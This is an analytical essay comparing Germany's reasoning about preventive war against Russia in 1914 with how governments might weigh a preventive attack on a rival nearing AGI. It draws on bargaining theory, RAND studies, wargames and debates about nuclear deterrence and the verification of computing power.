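Sukhomlinov's boasting also helped to frighten the German government about the Russian army, whose weaknesses he knew better than almost anyone. In June 1914 he inspired a Russian newspaper article headlined "Russia is Ready, France Must Be Also", which caused a stir in Germany.

Other Russians wanted war for reasons that had little to do with decline. Mikhail Rodzianko, president of the Russian parliament, argued for conquest, telling the tsar in spring 1913 that Russia must have the Straits and that the public would greet a war with joy. Sazonov later recalled a conviction in court and military circles that a favourable moment for settling accounts with Austria-Hungary "was approaching". People who believed that had a reason to wait. The Russian record contains very little like Waldersee's memorandum of May 1914,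 in which he argued that Germany's good chance of winning would soon be gone.

### Whether France and Russia reasoned as Germany did

Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker both reject Trachtenberg's parallel. Copeland argues that France and Russia would have preferred to keep the status quo or, failing that, to negotiate. They mobilized because they believed, correctly in his view, that Germany was bent on war and that fighting was days away. That is closer to pre-emption than to prevention. Schuker argues that in France and Russia only soldiers thought in preventive terms, and that they had little power. In his words, "only in Germany did the governing elite conjure up an excuse to strike first".

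Copeland's reply fits the events of late July well. It explains why Castelnau could be pleased with the occasion without having created it, and why Poincaré's government was so anxious for Germany to be the one to declare war. Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that after his government met on 24 July the war was "already a decided thing".

But that meeting took place before any great power had mobilized. Russia's secret preparations in the following days helped cause the danger they were meant to guard against, and the Russians knew they might. Trachtenberg points out that the Russians would not have needed to keep the measures secret if they had been harmless. Sazonov cannot have thought war certain, because on 27 July he told the German ambassador that the powers should build "a golden bridge for Austria".

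Copeland also cannot explain what people said in 1912 and 1913, when no attack was imminent. Schuker's argument about soldiers explains most of those statements, but Poincaré was a civilian, and so was Alexandre Millerand, the French war minister, who complained in late 1912 that Russia was being too soft over Serbia. French ministers were willing to risk war over the Balkans well before Sarajevo. However, they were prepared to support Russia if Austria-Hungary forced a confrontation, whereas Bethmann encouraged Austria-Hungary to force one. The French and Russian evidence shows that accepting war was common in 1914, but it falls far short of showing that Paris or St Petersburg wanted to start one because they feared what might happen by 1917.

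### Everyone's favourite year

In *Better Now Than Later*, the political scientist Jack Snyder (2014) posed the puzzle in its usual form, asking how all the great powers of continental Europe could regard 1914 as a good moment for war. Only one side can win, so if Germany's chance of winning falls from 60 per cent to 40, its opponents' chance must rise from 40 to 60. Both sides may be confident of winning if one of them is mistaken, but if they agree about how the odds are changing, they cannot both expect their chances to get worse.

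Snyder's answer depends mainly on alliances. In *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (Good Authority, 2014), a short version of the argument, he writes that France and Russia each worried about facing Germany alone in a later crisis. In 1914 both were armed and committed to each other, so fighting together looked better than waiting. Backing down would also have weakened them, because Germany and Austria-Hungary could then have disarmed Serbia, won over other Balkan states and tightened their hold on the Straits, on which Russia's grain exports depended.

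Snyder adds that the powers armed in bursts, so each could seem to be rising or declining over two or three years whatever its long-term prospects. They also all planned to attack at once, although each would have done better on the defensive, and this made an early war look like a solution. *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, a notice from SIWPS, Snyder's institute at Columbia University, gives domestic politics as the other half of his explanation. France, for example, had extended military service to three years in 1913, but the left did well in the 1914 elections and many of its deputies wanted to shorten it again. French generals therefore had reason to wonder how long their army would stay at its new size.

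France is the best test of the argument about alliances, because the French fear of abandonment is well documented. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that France and Russia together have a 60 per cent chance of beating Germany in 1914 and a 70 per cent chance in 1917, but that France alone would have only 20 per cent. If a French leader thinks there is an even chance that Russia will stay out of a war in 1917, he expects France's chance of winning to fall from 60 per cent to an average of 45 per cent, even though the alliance is getting stronger.

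A German leader who expects to fight both countries whenever war comes sees his chances of winning fall from 40 per cent to 30, so he too prefers to fight in 1914. But if he thought, as the French leader does, that Russia might well stay out, his chances in 1917 would average 55 per cent, and he would wait. Fear of abandonment can therefore make both sides prefer war in 1914 only if they imagine different future wars. French leaders had in mind a quarrel over Morocco or the Rhine, and German leaders one over the Balkans.

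That account is believable, and it helps explain a mistake in Berlin. Gottlieb von Jagow counted on Russia and France to avoid a war, but he overlooked how much each feared what would happen to the alliance if it let the other down. German leaders wanted to split the alliance, so they knew it might break, but they do not seem to have considered that France and Russia would fight to hold it together.

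Snyder's resolution does less well at explaining why each country wanted war. German leaders expected Germany to decline even if nothing happened, whereas France and Russia expected to decline if they gave way to an Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia. Without that attack, they could have waited comfortably for the Great Programme. The Entente's reason for fighting in 1914 was therefore largely a result of what Austria-Hungary and Germany were doing, so Copeland's reply to Trachtenberg applies to Snyder as well.

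Russia fits the title of Snyder's article worst, because its army would have been much stronger in 1917. In France, even Castelnau would have liked another year. Jack Levy's response and Snyder's answer appeared together as *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015), and the doubt in that title is justified. For Russia, 1914 was at most better than some later year in which it might have had to fight without France.

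### The commitment problem

Snyder also meant his puzzle as a criticism of bargaining theory, which explains war as a failure to reach agreement between governments that know their own interests. The theory starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Two states that fight over a province end up dividing it somehow, and both lose men and money by fighting. Both would be better off agreeing to the same division without a war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments so often fail to do this.

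One answer is that the two sides disagree about who would win, and each has reason to exaggerate its strength. Slantchev (2014) treats this as "mutual optimism" in *Rationalist Theories of War*, a set of university lecture notes. It fits the summer of 1914 quite well, because the French General Staff was sure of victory and Waldersee was sure that Germany still had a very good chance. Sukhomlinov's bluster is a good example of the exaggeration.

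The other answer is the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise to be generous when it is stronger, but no court or world government can hold it to that promise. The declining state knows that its rival will be able to demand new terms later, so it may reject a bargain that would suit both sides today. Fearon argued that preventive war between rational states comes from this problem, and Robert Powell developed the theory in 2006. Levy writes that the commitment problem is one of only two or three ways rational states can end up at war in bargaining theory.

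This can happen even if nobody is aggressive or mistaken. Russia could have been as peaceful in 1914 as Schuker believes and still been unable to reassure Germany about 1917, because no Russian minister could bind his successors. Jagow had this kind of worry about the governments that might follow Sazonov's.

### A simple rule, with invented numbers

A simplified version of the theory gives a rule for when war becomes attractive. Measure everything as a share of whatever the two sides are disputing. War now is attractive to the declining side when

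fall in its chance of winning > its own war costs + its rival's war costs.

The rival's costs matter because they determine how much the rival would concede to avoid a war. Suppose Germany's chance of beating Russia falls from 60 per cent to 40. These numbers, and the costs below, are invented. No historian has measured the real ones.

Suppose first that a war would do damage equal to 15 per cent of the stake, 8 per cent to Germany and 7 per cent to Russia.

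1. If Germany fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of the stake less its costs of 8, which makes 52.
2. Once Russia is stronger, Russia can expect 60 per cent from a war, less its costs of 7, which makes 53. It will accept nothing below that, so Germany can keep at most 47.
3. Germany prefers 52 to 47, so it fights now.

If the costs of war are 30 per cent, or 15 for each side, the answer changes. Fighting now is worth only 45 to Germany. A stronger Russia would also get 45 from a war, so it would accept a deal that left Germany as much as 55.

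| | Joint costs of 15% | Joint costs of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in Germany's chance of winning | 20 points | 20 points |
| What Germany expects from war now | 52 | 45 |
| The most a stronger Russia would leave it | 47 | 55 |
| Is war now attractive to Germany? | Yes | No, if Russia is generous enough |

The last entry shows only that a stronger Russia *could* leave Germany 55, and Russia might demand much more. Germany would expect only 25 from a later war, so Russia could push it down to about 25 before Germany preferred to fight. High war costs make a peaceful settlement possible, but they don't guarantee that Germany will get it. The rule therefore identifies cases where no later settlement could satisfy the declining side, but it overstates the chance of a settlement in other cases.

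### What the rule leaves out

The most important omission is anything the rising side could hand over now. In the example with joint costs of 15 per cent, Germany is 5 points short of what it would need to keep the peace. War now would be worth only 33 points to Russia (a 40 per cent chance of winning, less costs of 7), against 53 if it can wait. Russia could therefore give Germany something worth between 5 and 20 points, and both would be better off than if they fought.

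In this fuller version of the theory, a shift in power leads to war only if the rising side cannot give its rival enough, soon enough, in a form it cannot take back later. A slow shift is easier to manage because the rising side can compensate its rival a little at a time, while a sudden shift may require more at once than the rising side has to give.

The rule also assumes that the stronger state will certainly use its strength. Levy says the strength of a preventive motive depends partly on the probability of a future war. Suppose instead, in the example, that there is an even chance Russia will never press its advantage and will leave Germany with 60. If Russia does press, Germany keeps 47 as before. Waiting is worth 53.5 on average, slightly more than the 52 Germany expects from fighting at once. Even when war would do little damage and the decline is steep, moderate doubt about Russian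 hostility is enough to make peace the better choice. Schuker's complaint that German leaders never seriously examined Russia's intentions therefore weakens their case more than any correction to the number of Russian divisions.

Costs raise another difficulty. If Bethmann and Moltke meant their predictions of ruin, they expected enormous costs on both sides, and under the rule they should not have fought. A defender of the theory can answer that the rule measures costs only as a share of the stake, and that the stake was enormous too, since both men thought it was Germany's survival as a great power. That may be right, but if the stake can be as large as the explanation requires, the rule can be made to fit almost any war. It is safer to use the rule to work out what German leaders would have had to believe than to prove that they were rational.

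Finally, the rule covers only two players, but Snyder's French example depends entirely on a third country. The German General Staff feared Russia and France together, and German leaders changed their minds several times about whether Britain would fight.

### What Russia could have offered

A bargain that removed the German motive would have had to change the forecast for 1917. Russia had three plausible things to offer.

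Russia could have slowed down the Great Programme or stopped building strategic railways in Poland. Either step would have addressed what Moltke feared, and cheating would have been slow and easy to see, because Russia could not have laid a main line to the frontier or trained several hundred thousand extra recruits in secret. But the railways were a condition of its French loans, so Russia would have lost money as well as security. It would also have wanted something in return from Germany, which had just enlarged its own army. And because a later tsarist government could have started again, Germany would have gained a few useful years but not a permanent solution.

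Russia could have loosened its alliance with France. Bethmann wanted this most, and the General Staff's forecast would have looked very different without a war on two fronts. But this was close to unthinkable for Russia, which would have faced a stronger Germany without its main ally and lender. Russia would have had to rely on German goodwill, which is the same commitment problem with the roles reversed.

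Russia could also have given way over Serbia, and Sazonov was prepared to go part of the way. On 27 July he told the German ambassador that there must be some way to give Serbia "her deserved lesson" while respecting its sovereignty, and Russia had already considered advising the Serbs not to resist. This was the easiest concession for Russia to make and the only one that anybody discussed. It would have helped Austria-Hungary and so, indirectly, Germany, but it would have left Russia's army and railways as they were.

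Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought the powers gave to the terms of a settlement. Russia and France did not seriously work out how Austria-Hungary might punish Serbia without destroying it, and Germany showed little interest in any political solution until the very end. He attributes the delay partly to the fact that governments in such crises make concessions only when they feel the danger of war, which gives each a reason to let the danger grow before it offers anything.

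That explains why the bargaining came late, but not why it never covered Russian armaments. In July 1914 Germany did not ask Russia to limit the Great Programme, although German leaders often voiced their fear of it in private. They may have thought the request hopeless, as the theory would suggest, or they may never have thought of Russian growth as something to negotiate about. In the second case, Germany's decision for war did not result from a bargain breaking down over the commitment problem, since nobody had tried to make one.

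### What the theory assumes about German preferences

Under the rule, Copeland's ranking of Berlin's preferences, with a continental war at the top, fits leaders who thought Germany's decline would be steep enough to outweigh the losses from a war. The ranking he attributes to Trachtenberg fits leaders who thought the opposite. Historians can't use the theory to choose between the rankings, because it takes as given the two estimates they are arguing about.

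In an article of 1990–91, Levy asked whether leaders' interests and constraints explained the war better than their mistakes in handling the crisis. He concluded that war was already likely when Franz Ferdinand was murdered, given the alliances, the balance of power, what each government wanted and its troubles at home. Leaders had a little room for manoeuvre, and less as July went on. On this view, a more skilful Bethmann could have done something to prevent the war, but only by acting early.

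Levy's view that German leaders wanted a war to stop Russia's rise is compatible with his view that Bethmann would have most liked the Entente to break up. A broken Entente would have removed much of the danger of 1917 with almost no loss to Germany, so a leader who followed the rule would have preferred it to any war. Copeland's list of outcomes omits this possibility because it does not distinguish a peace that splits Germany's opponents from one that leaves them united.

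The distinction may explain some of Bethmann's behaviour at the end of July. If Britain, France and Russia had jointly arranged a settlement over Serbia, they would have come out of the crisis closer than before, and the forecast for 1917 would have been just as bad. Bethmann had little reason to work hard for such a settlement, which fits his half-hearted handling of "Halt in Belgrade". Grey's warning then meant that a war in 1914 would be more damaging and harder to win. That reduced the advantage of fighting before 1917 and gave Bethmann a reason to press Vienna after all.

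## How a state watching a rival near AGI resembles Germany in 1914

Bethmann had to weigh the harm a war would do against a forecast of Russia's growth, and Burdette and Demelash expect leaders watching a rival near AGI to do much the same. RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published their framework in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research. The right-hand column applies them to Germany.

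| What leaders weigh | Germany in July 1914 |
| --- | --- |
| What kind of shift in power they expect | A larger and faster Russian army by about 1917, with no sign of a later German recovery |
| How well each preventive strategy would work | Only a European war could stop Russia's growth by force. Waldersee was confident of winning one, Moltke less so. |
| What each strategy would cost | Moltke expected a war to ruin Europe for decades, and Britain's entry would make it worse. |
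| Whether conflict with the rival, or excessive demands from it, seems inevitable | Moltke thought war was inevitable. Jagow expected Russia to use its strength in the Balkans and beyond. |

Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of preventive war is greater when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and greatest when they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack. They think war is unlikely in absolute terms. Burdette and three colleagues took the same view in an article that RAND summarizes, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

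They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Both kinds of state are watching a rival near AGI, and Germany had something in common with each. It had a military lead that it expected to lose, like a state with a monopoly, but it also feared being at the mercy of a stronger neighbour, like a state about to be left behind.

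The RAND study echoes 1914 once, when Burdette and Demelash warn that desperate leaders "might roll the iron dice". Bethmann used the same image on 1 August 1914, when he asked God to help Germany if the iron dice had to roll. The point-by-point comparisons with Germany below do not come from Burdette and Demelash or the other writers on AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take their historical examples mainly from the atomic bomb and nuclear arms control. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also draw on the nuclear age.

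### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme forecast about AGI is that it will give the first state to develop it a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest define this as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that ability indefinitely. They doubt that AGI would provide it, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation to a level it could accept. But they think rivals might still fear "trampling", in which the United States uses such an advantage to end their existence as independent countries.

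German leaders did not expect Russia to become that powerful. They feared losing a war to Russia and France together, or having to give way to Russian threats. But some of them, including Bethmann, according to Riezler, did think the change would be permanent.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that belief in a decisive strategic advantage is enough to give a state an incentive for preventive war. Katzke and Futerman develop this into a criticism of Americans who want to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The case for racing depends on superintelligence giving its first owner a decisive military advantage, and on governments knowing this. If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China or Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. They call such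 an attack pre-emptive, but in the terms used for 1914 it would be preventive.

They see three ways a state could race without much risk of this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves. None of the equivalent conditions held for Russia in 1914. The German General Staff had studied Russian growth for years, and Russia could not hide hundreds of thousands of recruits or a main railway line. Moltke had also just failed to get the larger army he hoped would let Germany keep up.

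### A fear with a date

German leaders linked their fear of Russia to particular years, such as 1916 for the Kaiser and 1917 for the General Staff. These dates were rough, but they were based on things Russia had scheduled, such as its yearly intake of recruits.

Forecasts of AGI have dates too, though they vary much more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that estimates of the time remaining have since shortened quickly, that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived.

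The sooner a government expects its rival to have AGI, the less time it has for peaceful remedies. A government that believed the 2047 forecast could spend ten years on its own research or on negotiating a treaty before it had to consider force. If it expected its rival to have AGI in two years, most of those remedies would come too late. Germany had this problem in 1914 with its new railway lines, which were still years from completion. If forecasts shorten quickly, a remedy that looked fast enough when a government chose it may become too slow.

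More than half of those who answered a further survey question thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A government that agreed would believe that growth will be explosive and change will be rapid, two of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

### Belief and the real balance of power

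In July 1914, German officers feared the army they forecast Russia would have by 1917. Russia's military programme would have frightened them less if they had given more weight to its troops' poor training.

For AGI, too, a government's beliefs could matter more than the facts. Patell and Guest point out that if America's rivals feared a decisive strategic advantage enough, their fear could lead to war even if such an advantage were technically impossible. They cite AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

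Clark thinks the risk depends largely on whether leaders become "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will transform everything. Advisers who tell leaders how powerful AGI could be might therefore make them more willing to attack. Something like this happened in Berlin, where the military's forecast of Russian power influenced Bethmann.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a reason to expect beliefs to stay close to the truth. It describes China as a competent state with advanced espionage, which could probably follow technical developments inside American projects. China's beliefs about American superintelligence would then depend heavily on how the projects were really going. But IAPS also notes that doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people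 in China than in the United States. Such doubts would lower the risk of a preventive attack while they lasted. If events proved them wrong, the Chinese government might have to revise its view of the balance of power suddenly.

The German case suggests that good intelligence does not solve the problem, since German officers knew how fast Russia could mobilize but not whether it would attack. Foreign observers of AI may face a similar gap, because they can see a data centre being built but cannot easily tell what the models inside it can do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often misleading. They warn that two governments could therefore both go to war expecting to win, as French and German officers did in 1914.

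### Promises of restraint

The commitment problem arises for AGI as it did for Russian rearmament. Patell and Guest divide it into two difficulties. A state that would suffer for breaking a promise today may be able to break it with little harm to itself once AGI has made it enormously rich and strong. The state's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because power changes its current leaders. Jagow had this second worry about Russia in July 1914.

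They express the second difficulty as a simple rule. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the weaker state, *V* what it would lose if its rival trampled it, and *p* the chance that a rival with peaceful intentions today turns aggressive after getting AGI. If the weaker state waits, it can expect to lose *p* × *V*, so it will hold back only if

p ≤ c / V.

If trampling would be five times as bad as a preventive war, the weaker state should attack when it puts *p*, the chance of a change of heart, above one in five. If trampling would be twenty times as bad, one in twenty is enough. Stephen Schuker in effect criticized the German leaders of 1914 for assuming that *p* was close to 1 without examining it.

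Patell and Guest consider several ways in which the United States could make its restraint believable.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Make public promises that would be embarrassing or costly to break | The penalty must be at least as large as the gain from dominating others. |
| Sunk and instalment costs | Pay a price now or later, whatever the country does | An aggressive state would pay it too, to avoid being attacked. |
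| Reducible costs | Pay a price now and recover it by behaving well | The price might have to be enormous. |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Make trampling technically impossible | Rivals would find the guarantee very hard to check. |

The least obvious argument is that sunk costs cannot signal peaceful intent. A signal is useful only if a peaceful state would send it and an aggressive one would not. But an aggressive state gains more by avoiding a preventive attack, because it keeps its chance to dominate everyone later. Any sacrifice large enough to deter it from sending the signal would therefore deter a peaceful state too.

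Some of the measures they propose could begin soon. They doubt that any one of these would be enough but think several together might be. The United States could hold regular talks with its rivals, appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over the use of force, and reduce the secrecy around weapons designed with AI. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave.

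Three further proposals are much more speculative:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** It would build weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked.
- **Automatic degradation.** An American first strike would trigger the shutdown of important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres.

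How far these measures would reassure a rival depends on what it already believes. If it is certain that the United States will get a decisive strategic advantage and wants to use it for trampling, Patell and Guest think the measures probably wouldn't fully reassure it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or how the United States would use it. A modest fall in *p* might then be enough to prevent an attack. The promise might also need to last only a few years if the rival expected to catch up.

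Germany was in much the same position. Bethmann was not certain that Russia would attack, so waiting might have looked tolerable if Russia had delayed its railways in Poland. Such a delay was the nearest Russian equivalent to a foreclosure guarantee.

### Serbia and Taiwan

Germans had feared Russia for years, but Bethmann and the Kaiser accepted the risk of a European war only when Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia gave them an occasion.

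Taiwan could be the cause of such a crisis between the United States and China. China claims the island, while the United States sells it arms and has long avoided a clear commitment to fight for it. The two countries would have this dispute even if nobody were trying to build AGI. But a Chinese government that expected the United States to reach AGI first might take a risk over Taiwan that it would otherwise refuse, because waiting would seem more dangerous, as it did to Bethmann.

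The American position on Taiwan also resembles Britain's in July 1914. Bethmann hoped for British neutrality until he read Grey's warning, more than three weeks after the blank cheque. A government planning to act against Taiwan could make the same mistake about the United States.

In one respect, Taiwan would be a more dangerous occasion for war than Serbia was. Defeating Serbia would not have weakened Russia's army or railways. A war over Taiwan could directly slow the American AI effort, because factories on the island make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Katzke and Futerman name chip factories among the likely targets of an attack on a superintelligence project. But such a war would also hurt China and most of the world economy, so Beijing has a strong reason to avoid it.

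### Efforts to keep up

The German army law of 1913 and the French and Russian army increases that followed it are an example of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe.

Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States could start a similar cycle with China, which they think does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rivals read such statements even if Trump and the commission were addressing Americans, just as Germans read the Russian article that Sukhomlinov inspired in June 1914.

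Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons, though meant to reassure rivals, might alarm them if they concluded that such weapons were close.

Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid the race because each would prefer that nobody raced. They illustrate this with invented scores. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one in nine. On these numbers, even a rather unreliable inspection system would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

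The result depends on the score of 2 that Katzke and Futerman give to winning the race. They score it so low because they expect the winner to risk war, loss of control over its own AI, and the end of democracy at home. A government that thought it could win safely might score victory at 15, and it would then race even if it trusted its rival completely. The German generals who wanted war in 1914 were not reassured by Russia's peaceful conduct in earlier crises either, but in their case this was because they expected that conduct to change.

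### How players have behaved in exercises

No government has yet faced a rival close to AGI, so the best available evidence of how one would behave comes from war games. Katzke and Futerman cite one in which the "runners-up" in an AI race regularly turned to direct military conflict. They quote its designers, who explain that a state that is behind "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks" if no treaty protects its independence.

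*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, Intelligence Rising, in detail. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort and chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others will do. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens and tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power.

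The designers drew their conclusions from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The games are still weak evidence about how governments would behave. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they both decided the results of players' actions and reported the lessons. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. One purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and many players already took those risks seriously. Eight games were online, and none of the others took place in China. Katzke and Futerman give no count of how often the runners-up attacked.

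RAND has run exercises that look more closely at how advisers reason. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an American president and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support.

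Participants disagreed about what the first state to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that might destabilize relations with China. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's finding that expectations about AGI drive the danger. In Berlin in 1914, Moltke and Waldersee similarly argued for war because of how strong they expected Russia to become.

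Other participants worried more about the safety of AGI itself. According to Predd and colleagues, they were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. The summary mentions measures to counter China's progress but no recommendation of a military attack. The participants also faced no danger from the crisis they were discussing, so the exercise is better evidence of how American advisers might argue than of what a president would decide.

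## How a state watching a rival near AGI differs from Germany in 1914

Moltke expected a European war to be ruinous, but he could still imagine Germany winning one. An American or Chinese general who proposed attacking the other country would have to assume that the enemy could destroy his country's cities within hours, whatever happened on the battlefield. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it makes war much less likely.

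### What nuclear weapons change

James Fearon, whose 1995 article asked why rational governments fight, argues in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons make the size of armies and economies matter much less than it did in 1914. Before 1945 a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do its worst to the population, but a nuclear state does not. Fearon's example is North Korea, which no great power can safely invade even though it has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the result, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may win.

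Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the motive for a preventive war as well as making one more dangerous. German officers feared that by 1917 a larger Russian army might beat theirs. China could fall behind the United States in AI, factories and conventional forces and still be safe from invasion, as long as some of its nuclear weapons could survive a first strike. Germany had no similar protection that would have lasted regardless of what Russia built.

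### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would struggle to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. For the first strike, it would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stocks at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon does not see how an AI, however capable, could reliably estimate the chance of success.

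The defender could also respond by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and choosing its missiles' routes at random. Fearon thinks the physical and engineering obstacles to perfect missile defence are even greater than those to a first strike, because an attacker could overwhelm the defence with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if AI produced a perfect missile defence, a state could smuggle a weapon into an enemy city or hide one on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the nuclear powers could even move them to large lakes such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

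Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more worried. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they think AI might be able to locate submarines and mobile launchers, which would leave a rival without a reliable way to retaliate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the main danger is a steady supply of new weapons rather than any particular one, because a state with far better AI could keep producing them faster than its rivals could counter them.

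This is a good reply to Fearon, because his argument depends on the defender having time to respond. But Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained operators and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Those delays would give the defender some of the time it needs. His case seems stronger, at least for the first few years after AGI.

Fearon reaches this conclusion partly by refusing to consider unlimited powers. He admits he does not know what anyone could do about an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he thinks policy discussion becomes meaningless once people can imagine any ability they like. That rule is sensible for an analyst, but a frightened government might not follow it. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

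Estimates of the danger differ widely. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives an over 50 per cent chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone had superintelligence. A reader who had looked into the same question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements, and a government would have little else on which to base its own estimate.

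Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a first strike in cold blood, but that in an intense crisis each side might worry that the other was about to strike. That fear could still cause a war. The motive would be pre-emptive, closer to German thinking on 31 July 1914 than on 5 July.

### What a rival can see

German officers could estimate Russian strength from recruits, guns and miles of railway, but a rival's AI abilities are much harder to judge from outside. Delaney expects this to get harder if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, though spies inside the leading project would help.

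Hacking makes the balance of power even harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems. Fearon expects this problem to have some benefit, because leaders who cannot trust their own systems will be less confident about any complicated military operation. He may be right about leaders who suspect they have been hacked, but hacking won't make unsuspecting leaders any less confident.

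Two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks it might be, if the race were also more open, because the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else has. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security.

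The German case suggests that openness would not always help. Moltke was alarmed because he could see Russian growth fairly clearly and could put a date on it, 1917. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is one year or ten years from AGI has no such date, and it may choose to wait or decide that waiting is too dangerous. Delaney, who favours transparency, admits that learning more about a rival's AI could make a country more worried.

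Brundage proposes a way to make AI easier to count, which would be the closest equivalent to Germany counting Russian recruits. Because a chip can do only so many calculations per second and few firms make the most advanced ones, inspectors could check how a country had used most of its computing power and try to keep the unexplained remainder small.

In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about inspection. Military and civilian AI often look identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would rather have leading states and companies form a "cartel" that made military AI easier to recognize, for example by running it on separate hardware. Russian railways also had civilian uses, but German officers could judge a line's military value from its route.

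### How large and how fast the change would be

The Great Programme would have enlarged Russia's peacetime army by about a third in roughly three years, whereas forecasts of how AGI would change the balance of power range from modest gains to world domination.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small, uneven steps, with slower gains in fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, where causes are hard to separate and chance plays a large part. He also expects new discoveries to take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, a country will not face a single moment when it must act or lose everything, so its motive for preventive action will be weak.

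Hendrycks and Khoja expect a much larger change once AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". To use invented figures, if one country starts this process six months before its rival and its research then runs ten times faster, it will have done five years' work at the old speed by the time the rival starts. This example illustrates why they think a small gap could become decisive.

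By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of this process were arguably visible, because AI agents had become crucial to AI engineering. That supports the first step in Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. It is weaker evidence for the step Mazarr and Fearon doubt, that faster research would quickly become military power.

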